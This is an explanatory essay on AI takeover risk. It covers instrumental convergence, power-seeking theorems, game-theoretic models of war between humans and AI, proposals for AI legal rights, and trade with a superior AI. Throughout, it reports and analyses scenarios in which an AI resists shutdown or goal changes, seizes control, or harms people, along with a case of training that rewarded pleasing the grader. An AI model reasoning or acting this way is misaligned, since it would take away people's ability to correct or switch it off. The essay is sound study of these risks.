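A curious AI does have a reason to wait. If it isn't sure whether human culture will stop producing anything new, it can put off replacing a city with a telescope until next year, but it can't easily bring the city back afterward. This argument is strongest while the AI knows little about us, and would weaken if the AI had a good enough record of human bodies and minds.

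### Interesting things on pins

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that people who expect an AI's curiosity to protect us confuse being interesting with being the most interesting thing possible. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. It might admire us because our left and right sides match, but it could get far more symmetry by rearranging our atoms. Even if only humans could satisfy it, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using as few resources as possible. Farmers who wanted eggs similarly bred chickens that lay faster and kept them in miserable conditions because that was cheaper. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same would happen with an AI that valued truth or beauty.

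When Patel put a similar point to him, Musk answered that an AI needs variety as well as numbers. This is a good argument that a curious AI would keep humans alive, just as a museum covering the whole history of art keeps more than its best painting. But the AI could keep humans as specimens, as museums keep butterflies, without caring whether they lived freely or well.

Alexander's main objection is that being an object of curiosity can be terrible. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might keep people in tanks, or dissect a few thousand to learn the basic principles and study the rest in simulation. Even an AI that studied happy people might move on once it had learned enough, just as scientists who built colonies of contented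 rats to see what would happen later went back to less pleasant experiments.

Some things can be learned only by observing free people. Caged animals behave differently from wild ones, and nobody would learn much about elections from people held captive. An AI that wanted to know how civilizations develop would therefore have a reason to leave at least one alone. Simulations wouldn't completely replace a real civilization, because the AI would need real people to check whether the simulations were right.

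Observation alone often can't distinguish a cause from a coincidence. An AI might notice that people with many friends live longer. To find out whether the friends are the reason, it could take away the friends of a randomly chosen half of the population and compare how long the two halves live. That experiment might provide more information than decades of observation, and an agent that wanted only information would not object to it.

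Musk may not want an AI that cares only about information. He told The Economist that an AI should also care about humanity and want people to be happy. An AI like that wouldn't run the friendship experiment, but it would protect people mainly because it cared about them, not because it was curious. Someone would also have to decide what counts as happiness, which is close to the choice Musk had hoped to avoid.

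### Investigation without a love of discovery

A superintelligence might not be curious. It would investigate the world, since an agent that knows nothing about it can't achieve much. But in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could do so without valuing discovery for its own sake. It could work out how much a piece of knowledge would help with its goals, which decision theorists call the value of information.

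Suppose a paperclip maker can mine only one of two iron deposits. The first would certainly yield 100 tonnes of paperclips. The second would yield either 200 tonnes or 20, with equal probability. Without more information, the machine should choose the second, which would yield 110 tonnes on average. If it surveys the second deposit before choosing, it can mine that deposit when it would yield 200 tonnes and otherwise mine the first for 100, for an average of 150. The survey is therefore worth up to 40 tonnes of paperclips to the machine, even if it has no interest in geology for its own sake. Such a machine would also study people, but only as long as that helped it make paperclips.

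Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI wouldn't need real curiosity to make the useful discoveries that people sometimes make while pursuing something that looked pointless. It could notice that such pursuits had been useful before, and decide always to investigate strange noises and to check odd patches of soil when that took little effort. They compare offering the AI a pill for curiosity to offering a person a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. The person doesn't need the pill, because they already open car doors whenever they want to get into a car.

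This is a strong argument against anyone who expects every superintelligence to be curious, but Musk's plan doesn't require that, because he wants to train curiosity into an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that an AI might value exploration for its own sake if its training had rewarded exploration, though they suspect it would later replace this drive with more efficient calculation. That would make sense if the drive was only a clumsy way of serving its other goals. But if discovery was one of its final goals, it would have the same reason to protect that goal as a paperclip maker would have to protect its goal of making paperclips.

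### Training an AI to be curious

Musk's plan therefore depends on training, and training rewards a system for what it does, whatever its reasons. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by finding lost Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. But it might have learned to be curious only about things that already exist. Once it was powerful, it might ban people from having children, because children would make the world more complicated.

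xAI has already had trouble with much simpler goals. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok attacked Jews and called itself "MechaHitler", as Fortune (2025) reported. In October 2026 Musk said that he had looked through records of Grok's training and found correct answers that the grading program had marked wrong. According to 凤凰网, the model then kept trying until it found an answer that would pass. That kind of training teaches a model to please the grader, even when the truth is something else.

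Musk told Patel that reality would be a better test, because a rocket with a design mistake blows up. This would probably produce an AI that was right about rockets, but Patel answered that it could be right about physics and still lie to people. He added that Soviet and Nazi physicists had made real discoveries while working for terrible governments. Musk replied that a scientist stuck in a system doesn't necessarily believe in it. That may be true, but it doesn't help his case, since the rockets worked whatever the engineers believed. Musk also wants tools that trace an AI's mistakes and deceptions to their origin in its training, which would help if they worked on a mind far more capable than ours.

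Alexander would rather build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, and could tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI whose own goal was curiosity might refuse to stop. But Musk thinks it would be foolish to assume that people could control machines with a million times humanity's combined intelligence. If he is right, designers can't build an obedient superintelligence, and can only try to give it good values before it becomes too powerful to correct.

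Even if xAI succeeded, its AI would probably not be the only one. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber says that once somebody publishes a recipe for self-improving AI, many users will give it different goals. Some of those goals will conflict with what humans want, and he expects the laws of physics and the supply of resources to determine which goals prevail.

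## Why would an AI that does not hate humans come into conflict with them?

An AI could fight people without hating them. Two countries may go to war over a river because both need the water, and a superintelligence might need things that humans also need or control. Many researchers expect this to be true of almost any final goal, based on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would want many of the same means, such as resources and survival.

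### How a chess robot could end up fighting its owner

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm. The transcript of his 2008 talk on the subject, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), describes a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

The robot's owner may plan to unplug it if it misbehaves. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to keep its owner away from the plug. More computing power would improve its game, so it also has a reason to break into other computers and copy itself onto them. Like the paperclip maker, it has a reason to protect its goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that it would therefore resist an owner who tried to make it care about checkers too. If the owner keeps trying to unplug it, the robot may develop what Omohundro,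 quoted in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), calls "the subgoal of permanently stopping the roboticist".

Bostrom gave the general argument its usual form in 2012. Some means would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. The table shows how this applies to two very different goals.

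| Means | Calculating digits of pi | Protecting coral reefs |
|---|---|---|
| Staying switched on | It can calculate more digits | It can guard the reefs for longer |
| Keeping its goal | A new goal would probably mean fewer digits | A new goal would probably mean fewer reefs |
| Resources | More computers | More ships and sensors |
| Better technology | Faster chips | Hardier corals |

A person can't survive without their body, but Bostrom points out that a program that can copy itself needn't preserve any particular machine. It might let people switch off one copy and still protect the goal that all its copies share.

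### Three routes to harm

An AI that calculates pi could compete with people for resources, because pi has infinitely many digits and more computers would always help. Once the AI had covered the deserts with solar panels, it could calculate more digits by replacing wheat fields with panels too. The land and energy that keep us alive would be far more useful to it than the atoms in our bodies, which people who make this argument often mention. All the people on Earth together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the planet's mass. Still, the AI might lose little by leaving us that land and energy if it could get most of its resources from space.

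An AI's industry could also harm people by accident. Suppose the AI ran its computers on fusion power and released a tenth as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun. That is about 600 times as much energy as humanity uses now, and it would warm the planet by roughly 6 or 7°C. An industry that started at humanity's present energy use and doubled every year would reach that point in a little over nine years. The AI would have no reason to prevent the warming unless it cared about people or the heat damaged its machines.

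People could also threaten the AI by switching it off, changing its goal or building a rival. If the chance of them switching it off was 1% each year, the AI would have a 37% chance of running for a century. It might therefore decide to disarm or kill people, though attacking them could be riskier than making a deal.

These dangers would probably peak at different times. An off switch threatens a fairly weak AI the most, but such an AI can't cover the world's farmland with solar panels. A far stronger AI could, but it might not see people as a threat unless they could build another superintelligence. Even if an AI and people had settled their conflict over the off switch, the AI could still crowd them out later.

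### Would it need an instinct to dominate?

Some people think this argument treats machines too much like animals. Animals fight over food, mates and rank because aggressive ancestors often left more offspring. Machines did not evolve this way, so people who expect a machine to want power may just be imagining themselves in its place. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker among those who raise this objection.

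The argument that an AI would come into conflict with humans assumes only that it has a goal, not that it is hostile. Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play while you are off, you should try to stay on. Bostrom thinks "drive" is a misleading word for such a motive. Nobody has a drive to fill in tax returns, but most people do it because they would otherwise get into trouble that interfered with their other plans.

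The objection gives us a reason to doubt that a machine would fight out of pride or revenge. Without such instincts, it would fight only when fighting served its goal. But pity and guilt also come from evolution, and they have prevented a lot of violence between humans. A machine without any of these instincts might start fewer fights than a person would but be more ruthless in them.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a different objection, that Omohundro's machines treat their goals as justifying any means. A chess robot that also cared about its owner wouldn't attack him to avoid being unplugged. Omohundro allowed for this. He wanted designers to build human values into AI, and by "drives" he meant tendencies that an AI will have "unless explicitly counteracted". So it matters a great deal how many goals would lead an AI to seek power.

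### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues studied this question mathematically. Their model has a finite set of states an agent can be in, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. It does not include any instincts. They asked which actions are best under most ways of assigning the rewards.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. The four outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the robot cares only about its average score over a very long time, so it chooses the outcome worth 4. There are 24 ways to assign the points, each representing a different goal. One of the rooms is worth 4 in 18 of them, so staying on is best for three quarters of the goals, although the robot doesn't value survival for its own sake. With 99 rooms, staying on would be best for 99% of goals.

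If an assignment of rewards makes switching off the best choice, the proof swaps the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms, which makes staying on best. Each assignment that makes switching off best therefore has its own counterpart that makes staying on best, so such assignments can't be in the majority.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards:

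POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect starting from *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent is already there. E is the average over possible rewards, and the fraction at the front converts a total over time into an average per step.

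If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being off has a power of 0.5, because the robot must accept whatever reward being off has. Standing in a hallway that leads to all three rooms has a power of 0.75, because the robot can choose the room with the highest reward, and the highest of three such random numbers averages 0.75.

Turner and colleagues also considered Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. They kept the rules of the game but replaced its scoring with arbitrary rewards. Under most of these rewards, the player's best strategy was still to avoid immediate death, because dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while a living player can reach thousands of other outcomes.

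This is a good reply to the objection about instincts, since an agent in the model usually avoids death without fearing it. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that the agent always finds the best plan and always knows which state it is in. "Most goals" means most ways of rearranging the rewards, with each counting equally, whereas real designers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they didn't prove that the agents would harm anyone. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower others.

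*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two later results that relax some of these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the tendency extends to a much broader class of decision-makers. Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent that learns one of the goals compatible with its training will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has also argued that trained systems don't aim to maximise reward, so they may have other goals.

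### Why useful does not mean likely

Power could be useful to almost every AI without being worth the trouble of getting. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that a billion dollars might help him achieve his aims, but trying to become a billionaire would take too much time and would probably fail, so he doesn't try. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI would threaten humanity in the way people fear only if it wanted power enough to take permanent control from humans to get it. Thorstad argues that neither the usual informal arguments nor the theorems establish that AIs would want power that much.

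Gallow also asked what we could predict about an AI if we knew nothing about its desires. He imagined drawing them at random from all possible desires, without favouring any outcome over another. In a single choice between two actions, the AI is then equally likely to prefer either. For example, it might want more computers for calculating pi, or it might just as easily dislike interrupting its calculations to get them.

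Gallow did find that an AI with random desires would lean towards leaving less to chance, keeping more choices for later, and protecting its own desires. The last of these is the part of the convergence thesis that Southan and colleagues reject. But Gallow found no such tendency to survive or gather resources. A novel and disruptive AI might even leave less to chance by ending its own life.

Random desires are a poor guide to real AIs, however, because most would be bizarre, such as a wish for one exact arrangement of every grain of sand on Earth. Companies train AIs to do things like run factories and carry out research, and money and computers help with both. But AIs also learn human values from their training text, and those values might make them unwilling to get money in some ways. A real AI could therefore be more or less likely to seek power than Gallow's random one, and we can't find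 out which by counting possible goals.

Thorstad shows how easily such counting can go wrong. He replaces the robot's off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are still three rooms, the best outcome is in Dreamland for 97% of the ways to assign the rewards. By the same reasoning that led us to expect a robot to resist shutdown, we should expect this one to enter Dreamland. If it would, designers have an easy way to make it safe. If it wouldn't, because it values all the Dreamland states about equally, we couldn't have learned much from the number of states in the original case either.

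This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as estimates of probability, but it does not affect Omohundro's argument, which starts from a particular goal. A chess robot would stay out of Dreamland no matter how many states Dreamland had, because there is no chess there.

### When power is worth seeking

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the claim that AIs would seek power. An agent has more power, as Tarsney defines it, when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of those outcomes. If one option lets an agent do everything another would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Survival usually has this advantage over death, since a living agent can still choose to do nothing. But most real choices trade one kind of power for another, and which kind is more useful depends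 on the agent's goal.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between a shield and a boost. The shield rules out one outcome of the agent's choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost raises one outcome of its choice to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each. An easily pleased agent that dislikes only one outcome should take the shield, because it guarantees something the agent likes. But the shield would give a demanding agent that likes only one outcome just an 11% chance of getting it, so that agent should take the boost.

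Tarsney thinks that predictions of power-seeking are most useful for an AI with a good chance of gaining near-total control. Such an AI could then bring about almost any outcome, so it would have reason to take control for the sake of nearly any goal, if it didn't have to give up too much in the process. In a world with many powerful rivals, trying to take control would be riskier and might set back the AI's other goals, so its behaviour would be much harder to predict. The argument is therefore stronger for the god-like machine that people imagine than for an AI with rivals of similar power.

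One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so easygoing that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### What else has to be true

To get from "power would be useful" to "the AI will seize power", we need several more assumptions:

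1. The AI pursues goals in the outside world over a long period.
2. It cares too little about people to give up much for their sake.
3. Taking power would serve its goals better than cooperating, even after the costs of a fight.
4. It is capable of succeeding.
5. Nobody notices the problem and corrects it in time.

Someone who gives each of the five assumptions an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are should put the chance of all five at about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Moderate disagreements about each assumption can therefore produce very different estimates of the overall risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) is at the pessimistic end. It argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals and that these would very probably be the wrong ones. It concludes that the expected outcome of building one with anything like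 today's methods is human extinction.

Thorstad is especially doubtful that an AI would care so little about people. An AI that slightly overvalues green tea has the wrong goals, but nobody needs to fear it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a much worse mistake, in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, it answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing needless harm. This is good evidence that an AI can understand what people mean by an instruction, but weaker evidence of how an AI would behave with real power, because it gives up nothing by answering correctly in a conversation.

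The five assumptions describe a takeover, but an indifferent AI could also harm people without one. If people had already handed it their factories, it could overheat the planet.

### Modest and short-term goals

A modest goal would give an AI less reason to take over, but it isn't always enough to prevent a takeover. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them to check, then build better instruments and check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if using resources had no downside for the AI and it had nothing better to do, it would never have a reason to stop. If each check carried even a small fixed penalty, the AI would eventually have a reason to stop.

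Giving an AI an urgent goal may reduce the risk of conflict more than giving it a small one. Gallow's example is an AI that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to conquer the world first, because that would delay the milk. But it might still push past someone who tried to switch it off on the way to the shop, so an urgent goal doesn't remove every reason for conflict.

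An AI that is easy to satisfy also has less reason to risk a takeover. Suppose an attempt has a 90% chance of giving an AI everything it wants and a 10% chance of leaving it with nothing. An AI that wanted only a good laboratory might get 95% of what it wanted by cooperating, so it would do better to cooperate. An AI that wanted as many digits of pi as possible might get only 5% of what it wanted that way, so it would do better to attempt the takeover.

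Designers could try to build only AIs with modest goals, but these would be less useful. A company would probably pay more for an AI that could run a research programme for ten years than for one whose goals extended only to the end of the day. The AI with ten years of plans would also have a much stronger reason to stop people from switching it off.

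## When would an AI and humans fight instead of striking a deal?

An AI that wanted something humans have could fight for it or offer them a deal. War destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful division would usually leave both better off. Conflicting goals alone therefore don't explain why an AI and humans would fight, particularly if they were about equally powerful and neither could count on an easy win.

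### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight even though both sides know beforehand that war will harm them. Suppose an AI and humans both want the output of a group of power stations, worth 100. The AI has a 60% chance of winning a war and taking everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the AI and 40 − 10 = 30 to humans. If the AI peacefully takes any share between 50 and 70, humans keep between 30 and 50, and both sides do better than they would by fighting.

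The bargaining range is the set of deals that both sides prefer to war. If the AI's chance of winning is *p*, and war costs the AI *a* and humans *h* as shares of the prize, the AI's share can be anything from *p* − *a* to *p* + *h*. The width of the range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The deal needn't be fair. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning and war would cost it 10% of the prize, it would accept nothing less than 80% of the prize.

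Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble. Division is often possible even when it looks difficult. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But an AI might need at least 90 of the 100 for one huge experiment and have no use for less. It would then turn down 70 and fight for its 60% chance of everything. A lottery with the same odds would spare both sides the damage of a war, but only if the loser accepted the result.

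The people who choose war may bear only a small share of the harm. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that a company that shuts down a disobedient AI keeps the benefits, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. If the company bore only 1 of the 10 in damage that war would do to humans, it would let the AI have at most 61 rather than 70. A deal would still be possible, but the range of deals both sides would accept would be about half as wide.

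### Attacking before it is too late

A deal can fail even when both sides know exactly how strong they are, because one of them may be getting stronger. Suppose the power stations produce output worth 100 each year for ten years, and whoever wins a war in the first year gets all of it. The AI has a 60% chance of winning now, but from the second year it will have a 90% chance.

If humans fight now, they have a 40% chance of winning 1,000 and lose 10 by fighting, so they can expect 390. If they keep the peace, the AI can give them at most 100 in the first year, because that is the whole prize for that year. From the second year, the AI could expect 800 from a war over the 900 left for the remaining nine years, so it would not settle for less. Humans could then get at most 100 over those nine years. Peace is worth no more than 200 to them, so they attack first.

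A binding promise would prevent this war. If the AI gave humans 40 every year, they would get 400 instead of 390, and the AI would get 600 instead of the 590 it could expect from fighting. But after the first year, the AI would get only 540 over the remaining nine years if it kept the promise, and at least 800 if it broke it. Humans can foresee this, so they don't believe the promise. Two companies could ask a court to enforce such a deal, but no court has power over both humanity and an AI as strong as humanity.

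Political scientists call an attack of this kind a preventive war. The humans in the example attack because they fear the peace they would have to accept once the AI was stronger, not because they expect it to attack them later. Fearon thinks German leaders had a similar fear of Russia's growing army in 1914, though he doubts that this alone caused the First World War.

Deals can also fail if striking first is a large advantage. Suppose the AI would win 75% of the time if it attacked first, but only 45% of the time if humans did. If the prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, the AI would attack unless it got at least 65, and humans would attack unless they got at least 45. Those add up to 110, so no division would satisfy both. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in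 the back. Even if they expect to meet every day for years, neither is safe, because a dead man can't retaliate. Fearon thinks that among states, first-strike advantages usually narrow the range of deals both sides would accept without eliminating it. They might matter more with an AI, if humans could shut it down only by surprise.

### Why AI and humans could be unusually prone to war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI. He argues that humans and AIs would be especially likely to misjudge each other's strength, that their relative power would change quickly, and that they would struggle to limit a war once it began.

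If the two sides misjudge their strength, there may be no deal that both would accept. If the AI thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and humans think they have a 70% chance, the AI will demand at least 70 and humans at least 60, which is more than there is to share. Fearon describes how, in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians without giving away its plans. An AI that had found a flaw in an army's computers would have the same problem, because the army could fix the flaw once the AI revealed it.

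Goldstein expects such mistakes partly because nobody has ever fought a war of this kind and scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory. People may also assume that AIs will always be docile and see no need to bargain with them. But an unpredictable war is harder to avoid only if the two sides predict different results. If both put their chances at 50%, they could still make a deal. Goldstein thinks their predictions could differ because AIs and humans may interpret the same evidence differently, and both will have reasons to bluff.

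Power could shift quickly because AIs improve, sometimes in sudden jumps, as companies train them on more data with more computing power. Some disputes would be especially hard to settle because the settlement itself would shift power. For example, if an AI agreed to have an off switch, humans could later use the switch to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

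Once a war begins, the two sides may still want to limit it. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. A coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons can be a focal point. Many focal points depend on the two sides being alike. A country may spare its enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own. But an AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

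A lack of focal points better explains why a war might become total than why it would start. Fearon doubts that two states that both preferred peace would fight only because they failed to coordinate, since they could talk. An AI and humans might also agree on limits by talking. For example, the AI might spare hospitals if humans spared data centres, even though no army has made such a deal before.

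### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein suggests a remedy for each problem. Better tests of AIs' military abilities, research into how they work internally, war games, and designing AIs to analyse evidence as humans do would all make misjudgements less likely. People could create focal points by separating civilian AIs from military ones, or by giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. They could also publish "price lists", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, which would match each human city with a group of the AIs' computers. Goldstein also favours letting AIs take part in democratic politics, because democracies almost never fight one another.

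Some of these remedies could work against each other. Giving AIs Antarctica would create a clear border, but it would also give them a base, and the handover could be the kind of power shift Goldstein warns about. He also suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, so they would find it hard to join forces. Building such varied AIs would be difficult if they all had to reason like humans.

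Goldstein would deal with power shifts by limiting how fast AIs improve and stopping them from improving other AIs. The power station example supports him, because slower progress would prevent the war. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rose by five percentage points a year until it reached 90%, instead of jumping there in the second year. The AI could then keep the peace by giving humans about 85 in the first year, 75 in the second, and so on, because humans would never do better by fighting. But by the seventh year their share would be down to about 10, so they would still lose most of what they had.

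Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human power. A much weaker AI would pose little threat, and a much stronger one might have as little need to bargain as someone stepping on an anthill.

### Trust or strike first

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models humans who either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and an AI that either cooperates or tries to seize control. Saklakov argues that peace cannot be stable if the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, because humans who understand its motives will try to shut it down first.

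The AI earns one point for each step of time it keeps running, and it values each step at γ times the one before. If humans shut it down with probability *p* at each step, cooperating is worth

1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))

Seizing control costs the AI *C* points and one step of work, but nobody can ever shut it down afterwards, so this is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − *C*

When γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1%, cooperating is worth about 50 points to the AI and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is the number of points the AI would lose by fighting. The AI should therefore fight if *C* is less than about 49.

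This result depends on the assumption that a takeover never fails. For two sides of roughly equal power, a 50% chance of success is more realistic. If an attempt with those odds costs 1 point and leaves the AI with nothing when it fails, it is worth 48.5 points, so the AI should cooperate.

The fixed risk of shutdown matters even more. In Saklakov's calculation, it stays the same even if humans decide to trust the AI. If trust reduced the risk to zero, cooperating would be worth 100 points and seizing control at most 99, so even an AI that cared nothing about people would cooperate. But the humans in the model can't offer to give up the off switch or make any other deal. Real humans could, though the AI might not believe them, so the model doesn't show that war is inevitable. It is a good argument against constantly threatening a powerful AI while offering it nothing.

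Fear could also start a war between two sides that meant each other no harm. In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) discuss Wolfhart Totschnig's argument that this could happen if humans and an AI could each destroy the other. Totschnig thinks humans should surrender first if the AI is likely enough to be cooperative. Mossakowski and Grass find this too pessimistic, because it assumes a game in which each side moves only once, with no time to build trust. They have a point as long as both sides could survive a betrayal. If the first betrayal would be fatal, more time doesn't help, because humans and the AI are in the same position as the gunslingers.

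### Do rivals usually avoid war?

Rivals in history and nature often trade, keep apart or ignore one another, which is some comfort. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the monkeys' young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Criminal gangs often divide up territory instead of fighting to the death, since even a weak gang can do a lot of damage. People swim away from jellyfish and ignore plankton. Greater intelligence needn't make an AI more warlike than other rivals, because it would make it easier to avoid people or trade with them, as well as to destroy them.

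This is a good reason not to assume a war, but it is a poor guide to how likely one would be. Most pairs of species never compete for anything important, so they have little reason to fight. When people have wanted the land that rainforest animals live on, they have often taken it. We also see only the species that survived. Wolves don't become much stronger every year, so the monkeys have no reason to attack them while they still can.

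States are a closer comparison, because they can bargain and their relative power changes. Most of their disputes end peacefully, but the historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights for AIs would make peace more attractive. Under current law an AI is property, and its owner can delete it or retrain it to have different goals. Threatening to punish such an AI achieves little, because it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein describe the situation with these payoffs:

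| | AI attacks | AI stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans stay peaceful | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attack brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks too. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

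A legal right not to be shut down probably wouldn't prevent a war. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans couldn't convincingly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and that it would help AIs only at humans' expense. They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. Courts could enforce billions of small contracts, such as one in which an AI provides a cancer cure in return for computing power, but they couldn't enforce a peace treaty between humans and AIs, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to sue. Both sides would gain from each contract, and a war would prevent any future ones.

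Suppose this trade raised what each side gets from peace by 3,000, to 6,000. A side that expected the other to stay peaceful would now do better to stay peaceful too. But a side that expected an attack should still attack, so trade would make peace possible without guaranteeing it. Each side should keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Larger gains from trade would lower this threshold, to about 17% if trade added 7,000 instead.

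An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence. The danger is that AIs could use their wealth to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein think this is less of a risk than it seems, because AIs that profited from trade would have a strong reason to protect it. But humans would also have to stay peaceful, and if AIs grew rich quickly, humans might want to attack for fear that they would soon be too weak to win. Trade doesn't always overcome that fear. Germany and Russia went to war in 1914 even though Germany was Russia's largest trading partner.

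Trade can protect humans only while they have something AIs want to buy. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, but an AI that needed less from humans each year would have less to lose by attacking them.

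## Would a far stronger AI have any reason to leave humans well off?

An AI strong enough to win a war easily wouldn't have to make a deal to avoid one. It might still leave people well off if their work was useful to it, or if it cared about them even slightly.

### Trading with someone who is better at everything

An AI could gain from trading with people even if it was better than them at every job, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in one day an AI can either design 100 drugs or mine 10 tonnes of zinc, while a team of people can either design one drug or mine 2 tonnes. For each tonne it mines, the AI gives up 10 drugs it could have designed, while the people give up only half a drug. If the AI trades them 5 drugs for each tonne, it gives up half as many drugs as it would by mining the zinc itself, and they get 10 drugs for a day's work instead of one.

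The example assumes that the people keep their land. Suppose they live on a field that feeds them, and the AI could cover it with solar panels to power robots that mine 3 tonnes of zinc a day. The people mine only 2, so the AI would get more zinc without them, even if they worked for free. Comparative advantage explains why the AI can gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but it could gain still more by taking their land.

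The economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people may still have well-paid jobs when AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI will be limited. But Smith allows for an exception, as Mohseni (2026) notes in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. If more energy means more computing, it could be profitable to starve people in order to build more AI. Something like this happened to horses and mules in the United States. Most of them disappeared once farmers had tractors, because they were no longer worth the cost of their feed, even though they could pull a plough as well as before.

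### Why a selfish ruler might hold back

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) is more hopeful. It considers a superintelligence that wants zinc for paperclips and cares nothing about the people who own the zinc, and asks what the AI would do as people's position gets worse.

At first, governments are still strong enough to punish the AI for stealing. It will buy zinc rather than steal it if it expects punishment, but it will expect punishment only if punishing it would cost people less than the theft does. If it steals zinc worth 10 to its owners, for example, they would punish it at a cost of 4 but not at a cost of 15. The AI can work this out before it steals anything.

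An AI too strong for humans to punish may still have rivals that are just as strong. If one AI takes all the zinc people mine in its territory, they can move some of their mining to a rival's territory, so each AI does better by taking only part of the zinc. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

People might have nowhere to go, because one AI rules everywhere. Thompson thinks it would still probably tax them rather than rob them, since people who lose everything have little reason to mine more. Suppose robbing them brings the AI 100 in the first year and 10 in every later year, while taxing them brings 40 every year. If the AI values each year's zinc at δ times the year before's, the two plans are worth

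Robbing: 100 + 10δ / (1 − δ)

Taxing: 40 / (1 − δ)

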